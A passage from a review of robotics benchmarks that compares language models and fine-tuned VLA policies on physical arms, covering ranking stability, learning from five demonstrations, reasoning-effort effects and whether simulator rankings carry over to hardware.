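| YAM (two arms) | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 85% | 6 of 10 |
| SO-101 (small, cheap arm) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 4 of 10 |

Unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so the SO-101 ranking is barely better than chance. The others are fairly solid.

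The VLA rankings differed between tracks. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. The order also changed from robot to robot. In the Fine-tune Track, which added a humanoid, the team measured a Kendall's W of 0.24 across the four robots, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. The tasks also differed between robots, so the robots themselves may not have caused the changes in order. The language models took no part in fine-tuning, so the only indication of how stable their order is comes from the Open Track, where Astra and Opus 5.5 swapped places depending on the robot.

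Fine-tuning made the VLAs much more useful. With 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 completed 84 percent of trials on the Franka and 94 percent on the YAM arms. The tasks weren't the same as in the Open Track, but someone who needs a robot to do one job repeatedly would probably still do better to collect demonstrations than to use a language model, which is more attractive when the job changes every day.

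### Learning from five demonstrations

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and Astra recordings of five human demonstrations of a task and let them control an SO-101 arm for up to an hour. The four tasks were operating a claw machine, stacking cups, folding a cloth and closing a lid. Each model had ten trials per task, with a full reset between trials and no human help.

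Astra stacked the cups in eight of ten trials, and Fable succeeded with the claw machine in six. Closing the lid required more precise contact. Astra closed it twice, and Fable never did.

Kim and colleagues then added 8 or 16 short recordings per task of a person correcting mistakes, such as moving a gripper sideways when it was about to miss a cube. Astra now closed the lid five times and Fable twice, and Astra stacked the cups every time. With ten trials per condition, a rise from two successes to five has a p-value of about 0.35, so it could easily be luck. But the researchers report improvement across the tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

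The clips may work better than ordinary demonstrations because they cover the situations in which models fail. A perfect demonstration never shows what to do when the gripper is two centimetres off. Some of the simulated demonstrations discussed earlier didn't help Astra, or even seemed to hurt it, so corrective clips would be worth trying in simulation too.

In a separate experiment with 20 trials per task, Kim and colleagues paired Astra with a fast local policy trained on 40 demonstrations of each task, half of them produced by Astra. The pair succeeded in 52 of 80 trials and the local policy alone in 41, a difference with a p-value of about 0.08. The pair's successful trials took 40 to 60 percent less time than Astra's did when it worked alone. Folding a cloth, for example, took 16 minutes instead of 31, with the same 55 percent success rate.

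These times leave out failed trials and any time spent fixing the hardware. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the times show about the effort of running such a system. A user would want to know how often the robot needed fixing and how long the repairs took.

### Reasoning effort on hardware

Hardware trials have rarely varied the reasoning budget. RoboColosseum ran its language models only at medium effort, and the second phase of Project Fetch ran Opus 4.7 only at maximum effort. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* varied the budget, but on an assembly task so easy for Astra that no effect could appear.

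The best evidence comes from Leet and colleagues, who ran both Opus 5.5 and Astra at medium, high and extra-high effort. Opus scored 38.2 percent at high effort and about 48.3 percent at extra-high. With 120 trials per level, that gap would have a p-value of about 0.11 if every trial had been scored as a pass or a fail, though partial credit probably makes the evidence somewhat stronger. The LIBERO-10 study found a large gain for the same model between low and high effort but tested nothing higher. The result from Leet and colleagues suggests that the gains may continue beyond high effort.

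The results for Astra are less clear. Its best score came at high effort on the ultrafast service, 1.9 points above its score at extra-high effort. This gap means little, because GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on two service speeds also differed by 1.9 points at the same effort level.

The limit of 40 moves probably makes thinking look more useful than it would under a time limit. Most trials ended because the model ran out of moves or made a mistake it couldn't undo, and thinking longer before each move could help with both. If each trial had ended after ten minutes, extra-high effort would have used up more of the time before the arm moved. A hardware test of reasoning should therefore report results under both kinds of limit, which only requires recording when the model completed each stage.

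### Whether simulator rankings carry over

None of these studies ran the same set of language models on matching tasks in a simulator and on hardware, so nobody has properly tested whether the models rank in the same order in simulation as on physical robots. Berman and colleagues say their Go2 runs generally agreed with their simulations, but they had too few trials to compare rankings.

Comparing separate studies gives a rough idea of whether simulated rankings hold on physical robots. The LIBERO-10 simulations and the physical trials by Leet and colleagues used similar software and the same kind of "move to" command. In the simulations at high effort, Astra was one point ahead of Argon, followed by Opus 5.5 and, far behind, Opus 5. On the physical arms at high effort, Argon came first, followed by Astra and Opus 5.5. Opus 5, which ran at medium effort, was in the weaker group. Only Astra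 and Argon changed places. The similar order is encouraging, but almost any reasonable test would put Opus 5 behind the other three.

Simulations have also predicted some kinds of failure. Models stopped short of the table both in simulation and in the office, and Fable's poor map-making in Drone-Bench led to its navigation errors with the real drone. Damage is harder to predict, because most simulators don't penalise a model for pushing too hard on a table. Before connecting the model to an expensive robot, a tester could record contact forces in the simulator and count the episodes that would have triggered a safety stop.

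RoboDojo would be a good place to test whether simulated rankings hold on physical robots, since it has 18 physical tasks as well as its simulated ones. A team could run six or more language models on matching tasks in both settings, with the same commands, images and limits, and count how many pairs of models came out in the same order. The team should also split the physical trials into two halves and compare their rankings. On RoboColosseum's cheapest arm, two halves of the physical data put only 59 percent of pairs in the same order. If RoboDojo's physical results were that inconsistent, a mismatch with the simulator wouldn't show that the simulator was wrong.
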